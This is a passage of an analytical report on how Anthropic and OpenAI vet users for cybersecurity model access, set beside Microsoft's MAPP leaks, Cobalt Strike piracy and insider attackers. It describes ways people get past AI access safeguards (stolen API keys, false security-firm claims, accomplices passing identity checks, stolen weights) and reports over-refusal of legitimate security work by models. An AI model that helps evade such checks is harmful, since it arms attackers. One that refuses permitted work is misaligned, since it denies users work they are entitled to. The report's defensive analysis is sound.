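Anthropic has another approach that depends less on credentials. It considers direct access to a model the riskiest, because a malicious user can keep steering the model towards harm. Claude Security, a product for its Enterprise customers, therefore runs Mythos 5 in the background and returns a list of flaws and suggested patches. The customer can't ask Mythos for an exploit. This seems a good way to help a hospital or a small software company that would struggle to apply for direct access. It isn't completely safe, since an attacker could also use the list of flaws. Anthropic intends the product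 for code that customers own, but anybody can copy open-source code into their own project.

### Approved users who still meet refusals

Security workers complained about blocks on legitimate work well before the new tiers. In May 2026, AppSec Santa (2026) described trying to analyse a worm that targeted Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Claude Code refused to discuss the worm and showed a link to the CVP, so the researcher applied. This is one person's account, but the task was ordinary malware analysis of the kind Defense Access now covers.

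Approved users face fewer such refusals, but still face some. Anthropic's *You have been approved into the Cyber Verification Program!* (2026), an email that a successful applicant received on 2 September, warns that approved users may still be blocked from legitimate work and includes a form for reporting mistakes. The approval covered basic penetration testing, red teaming and bug bounties, but not ransomware or systems for controlling hacked computers remotely. Anthropic also warns of mistaken blocks in all three new tiers.

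OpenAI measured how often its models completed requests for advanced attack techniques, such as getting past a login or combining several flaws. GPT‑5.5‑Cyber completed just 57.3% of the requests, even though OpenAI offered it only to specially approved users. Security researchers had complained of persistent refusals. The model's successor, GPT‑5.6‑Cyber, completed 95.0%.

On the same test, GPT‑5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of requests for the general public and 2.0% with Daybreak Blue. The test consists of offensive work that OpenAI reserves for Red, so Blue may still be useful for other work. But an individual who passes the identity check and buys a key gains little for offensive work.

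Other refusals come from settings that users can correct. Approval at OpenAI doesn't turn anything on by itself, and on the newer models the user or an administrator also has to enable Daybreak. At Anthropic, a person logged in to the wrong organisation's account gets the ordinary safeguards. The companies would need to exclude these cases when counting how often their safeguards wrongly block legitimate users.

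### Wrongly removed accounts and missing figures

OpenAI has admitted to a technical problem in its verification process. It removed access from the affected Daybreak Blue accounts and apologised. Their owners had to reapply under the current rules, with no guarantee of approval. OpenAI hasn't said what went wrong or how many people it affected. If the problem let people skip part of the check, some of those approved may have been impostors, but the honest users among them lost access through no fault of their own.

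Applicants have limited ways to contest a refusal. OpenAI's support staff can't overrule a failed verification or explain the checks behind it, so an honest researcher whose passport photo scans badly may be denied access without knowing why. Daybreak also isn't available in every region. Anthropic lets unsuccessful applicants reapply with better evidence after a week.

Neither company appears to have published how many people have applied for cybersecurity access, how many it refused or how many it later removed for misuse. OpenAI's figures of "thousands" of individuals and "hundreds" of teams refer to an expansion that was under way in April. Anthropic has given approximate numbers for Glasswing but apparently none for the CVP.

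Figures on misuse would be more informative in cybersecurity than in biology, because attackers are probably more common. At the invented rates used earlier for cybersecurity, about 1 admitted user in 159 is malicious, so a programme with 3,000 members would contain about 19. Even if monitoring caught only a third of them, the company would have about six cases to compare with the evidence it had accepted.

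## Earlier vetting of security firms by Microsoft and by the maker of Cobalt Strike

Since 2008, Microsoft has shared details of unfixed software flaws with security companies it selects. The maker of Cobalt Strike, a commercial tool for simulating attacks, screens prospective buyers. In both cases, most problems arose after the material had left the company's control. Microsoft expelled one company for a leak and suspected other leaks before two very large hacking campaigns. Most criminals who use Cobalt Strike have stolen copies and so were never screened.

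### A head start for defenders

Microsoft releases most of its security fixes on the second Tuesday of each month, known as Patch Tuesday. A patch also helps attackers, who can compare the old and new code to find the flaw. Before 2008, criminals and security firms both waited for the patches and then raced to find the flaws this way, as TechCentral explains. Through the Microsoft Active Protections Program (MAPP), Microsoft tells security firms about flaws before it releases the patches. A firm with a day's notice can update its antivirus software to block attacks on the flaw, which protects customers who are slow to install the patch.

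About 100 companies belonged to MAPP in 2025. To join, according to Microsoft, a company must:

- sign a non-disclosure agreement
- sell security products or services that actively protect Microsoft's customers
- write its own protections instead of relying on another firm's
- show that it can keep Microsoft's information safe until the release
- disclose any obligation to report flaws to third parties
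- not make or sell tools for attacking networks, such as penetration-testing software

The last condition rules out the kind of firm that Anthropic and OpenAI admit to their highest cybersecurity tiers. It also makes Microsoft's decision easier, because a company's product list usually shows whether it sells attack tools, though not whether anyone at the company works with hackers on the side.

Members also have to keep proving that they use the information for defence. Ten days after each Patch Tuesday they send Microsoft feedback, and after 30 days they report which flaws they built protections for and how well those protections worked. Microsoft can suspend or expel a member that falls short. A front company would find these requirements hard to meet because it would need working security products, but a real security company could meet them all and still leak the information.

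The non-disclosure agreement covers details of the flaws and how the programme operates, but membership is public and companies may advertise it. Spies who want early information about flaws in Microsoft's products therefore know which companies to break into.

Microsoft releases the information in stages:

| Tier | When information arrives | Who gets it |
|---|---|---|
| Entry | 6 hours before the patches | Members with a legal duty to report flaws |
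| Entry+ | 24 hours before | Other new members |
| ANS (Advance Notification Service) | 5 days before | Experienced members that share data on threats |
| Validate | By invitation | Highly trusted members that test Microsoft's guidance |

### The leak in 2012

The one leak that Microsoft has publicly attributed to a MAPP member involved Remote Desktop, a Windows feature for controlling a computer from elsewhere. Luigi Auriemma, a security researcher, found the flaw in May 2011 and gave it to the Zero Day Initiative, then run by HP, which passed it to Microsoft that August, according to SecurityWeek. Microsoft released a patch in March 2012. Two days later it learned of public code that used the flaw to crash computers, and a copy had appeared on a Chinese download site. In *Proof-of-Concept Code available for MS12-020* (2012), Microsoft acknowledged that the code appeared to match what it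 had shared with MAPP members.

That May, Wee (2012), in *MAPP Update*, announced that Microsoft had removed Hangzhou DPTech Technologies, a Chinese network security company, for breaching its non-disclosure agreement. Wee doesn't explain who at the company leaked the information, to whom or why. TechCentral reports that a researcher traced the leak to Chinese hackers, a claim Microsoft didn't make. The patch was already out when the code appeared, so the main danger was to people who hadn't installed it.

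### Suspicions in 2021 and 2025

The Exchange case was much more serious, but the evidence of a leak is weaker. Microsoft told its top tier about a critical flaw in Exchange, its email server software, around 18 February 2021. Hackers then compromised more than 60,000 email systems, many of them over the last weekend of the month. Microsoft released its patches on 2 March and blamed a state-sponsored Chinese group it calls Hafnium.

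People familiar with Microsoft's inquiry told Bloomberg (in a story republished by TechCentral) that the inquiry focused on at least two Chinese members of MAPP. Four members said they had given Microsoft detailed network logs. Microsoft declined to discuss possible leaks and doesn't appear to have published a finding. The security firm Volexity dated the first attacks to early January, weeks before Microsoft told MAPP members about the flaw. A leak from MAPP could explain the rush of attacks in late February, but not how the hackers first learned of the flaw.

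In May 2025 a Vietnamese researcher demonstrated flaws in SharePoint, Microsoft's document-management software, at a hacking competition in Berlin. Microsoft planned to release the fix on 8 July. It told MAPP members about the flaws three times between 24 June and 7 July, according to the Washington think tank FDD (2025). On 7 July at least three Chinese groups began exploiting the flaws. The attackers eventually breached more than 400 organisations, including the agency that maintains America's nuclear weapons.

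*Microsoft's Hacking Headache* (The Wire China, 2025) reports that security specialists found both the timing and the number of groups attacking at once highly unusual, and thought they pointed to a leak. That seems a fair inference, but it doesn't identify the leaker, who could have been a member's employee, a hacker inside a member's network, or somebody who had never belonged to MAPP. Other people also knew from the competition that the flaws existed. And Microsoft acknowledged that its July update had only partly fixed the problem, so some later attacks may have come from people who had simply studied the patch. A Microsoft spokesman told Bloomberg that there were "multiple working theories" about the cause, according to Claims Journal (2025).

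These cases show that a leak is hard to trace when dozens of companies receive the same information. Microsoft has sometimes watermarked the code it sends out, making small differences between copies that can help identify the source of a leak. This works only if the leaker passes on the original code, rather than, for example, explaining the flaw in a phone call.

### A defender with two masters

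China's rules on software flaws took effect on 1 September 2021. Duan and Xie (2021) summarise them for law-firm clients in *Brief Review of Provisions on Administration of Security Vulnerabilities in Network Products*. A company that learns of a flaw in its own product must report it within two days to a platform run by the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. People who find flaws in other companies' products are encouraged to report them to the state, but this summary lists no duty to do so. They may not give unpublished details to anyone abroad except the product's maker.

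On that reading, a Chinese MAPP member could legally keep Microsoft's secret, because the flaw is in Microsoft's product. Others read the rules more broadly. Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2026*, a legal guide, also applies the two-day deadline to organisations that run networks. In *Sleight of hand*, an Atlantic Council report, Cary and Del Rosso (2023) think that companies must also report flaws in products they use and that researchers seem to be covered too. They cite Alibaba Cloud, whose partnership with Chinese regulators was suspended after it failed to report a flaw in Log4j, software it hadn't made. Alibaba is also a MAPP member.

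After an example like that, a cautious Chinese company would probably report a flaw even if its lawyers thought it didn't have to. But passing on Microsoft's information before the patch would break the non-disclosure agreement. A company that wants only to protect its customers could therefore get into trouble with either Beijing or Microsoft, and its choice would reveal little about its intentions.

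According to Cary and Del Rosso, China's industry ministry shares the vulnerability reports it receives with the national emergency-response team, whose partners include an office of the Ministry of State Security, the country's foreign intelligence service. The intelligence ministry also runs its own vulnerability database, to which 151 companies supply at least 1,955 flaws a year. Cary and Del Rosso consider it almost certain that the intelligence ministry evaluates these flaws for use in attacks.

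The Wire China found 19 Chinese companies in MAPP, 12 of which were publicly listed as supporting that database. Ten of those 12 were in its top class, whose members must submit at least 20 flaws a year. The overlap is worrying, but it isn't evidence that any of them passed on Microsoft's information, since they could meet the quota with flaws they found themselves.

The reporting rule cannot explain the 2012 leak or the Exchange attacks, because both happened before it took effect. In 2025, when the rule was in force, a member told of a vulnerability 24 hours before the patch could have waited until the patch was public to report it and still met a 48-hour deadline. The rule creates a direct conflict mainly for members told several days ahead.

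### Less information, later

In July 2025 Microsoft stopped sending proof-of-concept exploits to members in countries that require companies to report flaws to the government. A spokesman said in August that these members would instead receive a general written description at the same time as the patches. Microsoft's current rules, however, allow them general information six hours before the patches. Its list of partners still includes Alibaba, Baidu and the Beijing security firm Antiy Labs.

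This seems a better response than expelling every Chinese member. Microsoft doesn't have to decide which companies are honest, because the restriction depends on the law they are subject to. It also limits the damage if one of them leaks. The Wire China reports that some members used to get up to two weeks' notice, so limiting it to six hours cuts an attacker's longest possible head start by a factor of 56. The drawback is that those companies' customers may now get protection later than other people.

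Microsoft had reasons to keep the Chinese members. They help protect its users in China, and Chester Wisniewski of the security firm Sophos told Bloomberg in 2021 that Microsoft also learns from what members in rival countries share. Qihoo 360, another Chinese company, was among MAPP's top contributors in 2019. Microsoft removed it in 2020 because of American export controls, and TechCentral mentions no allegation that Qihoo had leaked anything.

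Some critics want shorter notice for everyone. Security Conversations reports that Katie Moussouris, a specialist in bug bounties, suggested going back to the original 24 hours. Its author particularly objects that the Validate tier gives exploit code to companies the public can't identify, before customers have a fix. Shorter notice would have a drawback, because five days is useful to a firm that has to test a new protection on millions of computers. But the restriction on Chinese members doesn't address the risk from a careless or hacked member anywhere else.

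### Cobalt Strike and its stolen copies

Security testers use Cobalt Strike to imitate an intruder who has already got into a network. A tester plants a small program called Beacon on a target's computer, where it receives commands from a server that the tester controls. Raphael Mudge released the tool in 2012, and the American company Fortra now owns it. Fortra vets buyers before it sells them a licence, which costs several thousand dollars a year per user.

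Criminals soon began using cracked copies of Cobalt Strike, with the licence check removed. In April 2023 Microsoft linked ransomware spread with cracked copies to more than 68 attacks on healthcare organisations in over 19 countries. A US court had just allowed Microsoft, Fortra and Health-ISAC, a group where healthcare organisations share warnings, to disrupt the servers behind these copies.

Police led by Britain's National Crime Agency followed with a week of action in June 2024. According to Europol, they gave hosting companies in 27 countries a list of 690 internet addresses linked to criminal use of the tool. By the end of the week, 593 of these (86%) were offline.

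Fortra reported in March 2025 that the number of unauthorised copies of Cobalt Strike seen in use had fallen by 80% in two years. Fortra and its partners had seized more than 200 malicious domains. The average time between spotting a server and shutting it down had dropped to less than a week in the United States and less than two weeks worldwide.

An 80% fall is impressive, but the figure comes from the company whose reputation was at stake, and it counts only copies that investigators could see. Attacks may not have fallen as much, because attackers could switch to other tools. Microsoft had noticed in 2022 that they were adopting Sliver, a free alternative that anyone can download. Taking a server offline also doesn't delete the cracked copy, which an attacker can install on another server the same day.

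Better vetting would have done almost nothing about these copies, because the people using them had never applied to buy one. But at least one ransomware gang, Conti, got a real licence. Brian Krebs, a journalist who read the gang's leaked chats, reported in 2022 that it had spent $60,000 to get one. About half apparently paid for the licence, and the rest went to a legitimate company that secretly bought it for the gang.

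Fortra's screening therefore seems to have cost Conti about $30,000. That might have discouraged a teenager, but the blockchain analysis firm Chainalysis estimated that Conti took at least $180 million in ransoms in 2021. Checking the buyer's registration or history more closely might not have helped, because the company was real.

### What an AI company can take back

A company that runs an AI model on its own servers has more control than Microsoft or Fortra did, because customers never get a copy of the model. The company can see what each account asks for and can close an account within minutes. Fortra needed a court order and help from police in several countries to do something similar. It also couldn't get its product back, just as a DNA company can't get back a gene it has already shipped.

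This advantage applies to the model but not to its answers. Once a model has written an exploit, the user can copy and sell it as easily as a MAPP member could leak Microsoft's proof-of-concept code. Closing the account only stops the user from generating more exploits. That may be too late for an unfixed flaw, because attackers can use one exploit on many targets before a patch arrives.

Conti's trick would also work against an AI company, because an approved firm could accept a fee to pass on a gang's requests. But the AI company might notice, for example if a small testing firm suddenly sent requests around the clock about networks unrelated to its clients. Fortra could not see what its customers did with a tool installed on their own machines.

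All of this depends on the model staying on the company's servers. If someone stole the model's weights, the numbers that make it work, they could run it without safeguards or monitoring, as criminals do with cracked copies of Cobalt Strike. Vetting customers would then matter little for that model.

AI companies could also copy Microsoft's question about legal duties to report flaws. A security firm that uses a model to search its clients' software may find flaws that its government wants to hear about before they are fixed. Even a firm that answers the question truthfully can be a risk. The AI company could let such a firm use the model to write patches but withhold working exploits, much as Microsoft still sends its Chinese members a description without the code.

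## Attackers with security jobs and attackers posing as professionals

In 2023, three Americans who worked for companies that help victims of ransomware (malicious software that locks files until the owner pays) began carrying out ransomware attacks themselves. North Korea has earned hundreds of millions of dollars by placing workers in foreign companies under other people's names. A better identity check might expose some of the North Koreans, but the three Americans would pass it because they were who they said they were.

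### Ransomware attacks by incident responders

According to The Record's *Cyber incident responders who carried out ransomware attacks given 4-year sentences*, Ryan Goldberg worked for Sygnia, a firm that companies hire after a hack. Kevin Martin and Angelo Martino both worked for another firm, DigitalMint, where they negotiated with ransomware gangs on behalf of clients.

The men used BlackCat, ransomware whose developers let other criminals use it in exchange for a share of the ransom. Their agreed share was 20%, according to the Justice Department's *Two Americans Who Attacked Multiple U.S. Victims Using ALPHV BlackCat Ransomware Sentenced*. The men's victims included medical and engineering firms, and they caused a leak of patient data from a doctor's office. One victim paid about $1.2 million in Bitcoin. If the three men split the remaining 80% equally, each got about $320,000.

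Martino also betrayed his employer's clients. While he was negotiating for five ransomware victims, the attackers paid him to reveal how much insurance the victims had and what their negotiating positions were. His employer didn't know, according to the Justice Department's announcement of his guilty plea. Holt (2026), in *A ransomware negotiator who colluded with attackers to scam victims was sentenced*, reports that officials said he had helped take more than $75 million from victims. Prosecutors mention only one ransom from the three men's own attacks, so most of that money presumably came from the clients. An AI company couldn't have prevented this by refusing Martino access, because he needed only a way to send messages.

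Goldberg and Martin pleaded guilty in December 2025, and a federal judge sentenced each of them to four years in prison the following spring. Goldberg had tried to flee, and the FBI tracked him through ten countries. Martino received a 70-month sentence in July 2026. Investigators seized $10 million of his assets, according to the Justice Department's *Florida Ransomware Negotiator Who Extorted and Attacked Multiple U.S. Victims Sentenced*.

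All three could probably have qualified for Anthropic's Defense Access, which covers incident response, because they had genuine identity documents and real employers and could have described their work truthfully. They could have met the published requirements for OpenAI's Daybreak Blue in the same way. Defense Access might not have helped them much, though, since it still blocks most offensive work.

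The background checks that Red Team Access requires would have missed these attacks for a long time. Prosecutors charged the men in November 2025, about two and a half years after the attacks began, and Martino's name became public only in March 2026, according to Security Affairs' *Former Ransomware Negotiator Sentenced to 70 Months in Prison*. Martin's employer hired him after the conspiracy had started, so its hiring process may have passed someone already involved.

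Anthropic's restriction of Red Team seats to a named team would have been a bigger obstacle. It would probably have kept out Martin and Martino if their employer followed the rule, because ransom negotiators have no obvious place on a team that tests systems. It might not have stopped Goldberg if Sygnia had put him on such a team. Sygnia might have noticed work that wasn't for a client, since he would have been using a company-controlled device, but he could have done that work elsewhere with another tool.

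### Stolen bug reports at HackerOne

In 2022, an employee of the bug-bounty platform HackerOne took reports that researchers had submitted and sent them anonymously to the affected companies, hoping to collect additional bounties (The Hacker News, 2022). The employee sorted incoming reports for many customers, according to TechTarget, so opening them was a normal part of the job.

The Stack reports that the employee had access from 4 April to 23 June and contacted seven customers. Researchers often find the same flaw independently, which gave the employee plausible cover. But on 22 June one customer doubted that a suspicious report was a coincidence and told HackerOne, which identified the employee in under 24 hours and dismissed them a week later. The company found no evidence that the employee had used the reports for anything except claiming credit and rewards.

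This person would have easily passed an employment check, since few employers in the industry look better on an application than HackerOne. The stolen reports could also have served as credentials. A software maker that believed the employee had found a flaw might have credited them in the CVE catalogue, and the credit would have looked ordinary to a reviewer at an AI company.

Anthropic would not have given the employee Red Team Access as an individual, but a one-person company with a recent CVE credit might have met the evidence rules, even if the credit was based on somebody else's work. Asking for several years of reports would have been a better test, because the employee had access for less than 12 weeks.

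### i-Soon and the firm that hacks for the state

Goldberg and Martino were dishonest, but no one has shown that their employers were. i-Soon, a Chinese security company, itself broke into computers for the Chinese government while also selling training and other ordinary services. Someone posted its internal files online in February 2024. In March 2025 US prosecutors charged eight of its employees, alleging that i-Soon had worked for at least 43 offices of China's intelligence and police ministries and had billed roughly $10,000 to $75,000 for each email inbox it broke into.

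Before the leak, i-Soon could have provided most of what Anthropic now asks of a smaller testing firm. It had been in business for years, described its services publicly and employed skilled people. It could also have submitted a redacted contract from a real client. A phone call to the company would have confirmed that an applicant worked there, and the managers would have had no reason to report the applicant for hacking, since they employed people to do it.

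Anthropic doesn't offer Claude in China, so its regional rule would have stopped i-Soon. A press search would also stop it now that its files have leaked. Neither check would catch a similar contractor that operates in a supported country and hasn't had its files leaked. The best remaining defence is probably asking who owns the target. For most tests, though, Anthropic relies on the applicant's word that somebody with authority has approved them, and i-Soon could have given that assurance as easily as an honest firm.

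### North Koreans on the payroll

North Korea's government earns money by having its citizens take remote IT jobs at foreign companies under stolen or purchased identities. These schemes brought in nearly $800 million in 2024, according to the Treasury Department's *Treasury Sanctions Facilitators of DPRK IT Worker Fraud Targeting U.S. Businesses*, published in March 2026.

American accomplices make the workers appear to live in the United States. Some run "laptop farms", homes where they keep employers' computers switched on so that someone abroad can control them. In October 2026 the Justice Department (2026) announced charges against 14 people and two arrests. It also announced enforcement operations at more than 40 suspected laptop farms in Texas and the seizure of about 187 devices. Prosecutors say the two arrested Americans helped North Koreans earn more than $3 million from about 70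 US companies. Some of those companies were in cybersecurity, according to *Two arrested as DOJ takes down laptop farms* (Greig, 2026).

Most of these workers seem to want salaries, although some have threatened to leak an employer's data unless it paid them. But one who worked at a security firm could gain access to a restricted AI model without applying for it. The firm would pass Anthropic's review honestly and then give access to an employee who wasn't the person it thought it had hired.

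Several of the current requirements would do little to stop a worker who applies under a real American's name. A background check would search that American's record. The worker's laptop would meet the requirement for company control even while sitting in a stranger's house in Texas. The Treasury keeps adding people to its sanctions lists, including ten more in October 2026, but a search of those lists misses anyone who applies under another name.

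Identity checks are a stronger obstacle, but the FBI has warned that North Koreans now pay Americans to get past them. Greig reports that the accomplices appear on camera, verify false identities and submit fingerprints. A live selfie would then show a real person with a matching passport. OpenAI also requires individuals to use a physical security key, but an accomplice could keep it next to the laptop and press it when asked.

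The FBI also says the workers are looking for identities that would let them apply for jobs requiring a US security clearance. This weakens the case for treating a clearance or fingerprint check as conclusive in any remote job. It matters less for the biologists whom the FBI clears to handle dangerous pathogens, because they have to work in a laboratory, where colleagues would notice if someone else arrived.

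Security firms could gain the same advantage by meeting every member of their red teams in person and checking their documents at the meeting. This would expose most people working under a false identity. The cap of 75 seats keeps the cost manageable, and Anthropic could add such a meeting to the security controls that organisations already attest to. The requirement would inconvenience firms whose testers all work remotely, but losing a client's data to an impostor would be worse.

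### Invented researchers and an invented firm

Other North Koreans have posed as security researchers to target real ones. In January 2021 Google reported that a state-backed group had created a research blog and Twitter profiles, then used them to befriend researchers and infect their computers. By March the group had a website for a fake testing company called SecuriElite. Google reported another round of such approaches in 2023.

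These personas worked because researchers often know each other only by nickname and published work. Anthropic and OpenAI ask for documents such as a passport or business registration, which an invented person or a firm that exists only as a website would not have. Even if the group had registered SecuriElite, it would still have failed the requirements for a smaller testing firm, which include a year of registration and recent evidence of work for a client.

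Qualifying through a recent CVE credit would have been easier, because it requires neither. Google found that the group had used previously unknown flaws, so the group had something worth reporting. It might have been willing to disclose one minor flaw to get a respectable credential.

In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed a hacking campaign that it attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The operators had told Claude that they worked for a legitimate security firm. That claim would not have been enough to get them into today's access programmes without evidence of their employer.

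### The attackers in Anthropic's September 2026 report

The Anthropic report that described the five biology projects also covers hackers who used Claude between December 2025 and August 2026. They included a suspected state spy, students, extortionists and a lone political activist. The table lists what each could probably have shown a reviewer and which of today's rules would have hindered them.

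| Attacker | Possible evidence | Likely obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Russian-speaking spy who targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe | Skill, and perhaps a front company | Client evidence, and the regional rule if the spy gave a true location |
| Chinese group, including two undergraduates, that targeted about 50 organisations | One student's internship at a security company | Regional rule; no Red Team Access for individuals |
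| Affiliates of ShinyHunters, a data-theft and extortion gang | In one case, bug-bounty payments | No Red Team Access for individuals |
| French-speaking activist who got into at least 14 organisations | None known | None, because the activist used other people's access |
| Russian-speaking extortion group that wanted an unreleased Claude model | Accounts that had passed identity checks on other services | Professional evidence for Red Team Access |

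One of the students had interned at Sangfor, a Chinese security company, and was interviewing for an offensive security role at another. A few years later, the student might have had a respectable CV and no public trace of the earlier attacks, in which case their employment history would have counted in their favour.

The ShinyHunters case is awkward for anyone who relies on bug bounties. One attacker claimed to have received genuine HackerOne payments of $2,000 and $5,000 for responsibly reporting flaws to two companies that the attacker had also broken into and extorted.

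The two payments add up to less than half the total HackerOne requires for its vetted pool. But under Anthropic's rules, the bounty profile might have sped up an application for Defense Access.

The activist ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen API keys, the codes that let a customer's software use a model. ShinyHunters affiliates used one victim's stolen key for about three weeks. Checking applicants can't stop someone who uses a stolen key instead of applying, and a hardware key for logging in doesn't protect an API key that a customer has accidentally published. If the stolen key belonged to an organisation with Red Team Access, the thief might also get the organisation's extra permissions.

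According to Anthropic, some criminal groups try to reach restricted models through AI vendors, outside evaluators and trusted access programmes. The Russian-speaking extortion group attacked about thirty AI companies in roughly four days and tried more than a dozen ways to reach an unreleased Claude model, all of which failed. These attempts suggest that organisations will become targets because they are approved, which strengthens the case for the security controls that Anthropic requires of them.

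### No public case of a misused vetted account

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI appears to have published a case of someone misusing an account or seat that the company had vetted for cybersecurity work. Anthropic says it found no malicious cyber activity on its Fable and Mythos models during the period its report covers. That is mildly reassuring about Project Glasswing, whose partners used Mythos. It is weaker evidence about the original Cyber Verification Program, which relaxed safeguards on Opus and Sonnet models. The attackers in the report used Opus, Sonnet and Haiku, and Anthropic doesn't say whether any of them had been through the programme.

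Even a clear statement that none had would be limited evidence. The three BlackCat attackers' employers failed to detect them for months, even though they worked in offices where people knew them. An AI company would have to recognise the same kind of person from their requests, many of which would look like normal security work.

Prosecuted cases also cannot show how common dishonest professionals are, because they include only the people investigators caught. Suppose a country has 10,000 incident responders and convicts three of them of ransomware attacks. If the police catch every offender, 0.03% of responders have carried out such attacks. If they catch one in ten, the figure is 0.3%, and if they catch one in a hundred, it is 3%.

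A prosecution can leave out most of what the North Korean schemes earned. The $3 million in the October indictment covers about seven years, but it is roughly 0.4% of what the Treasury estimates the schemes earned in 2024 alone.

Counts of banned accounts are similarly limited. Anthropic banned 832 accounts for breaking its cybersecurity rules between March 2025 and March 2026. We could use that number to judge how well credentials work only if we also knew how many of the account holders had a security job, a certificate or a record of bug reports, and how many honest users did.
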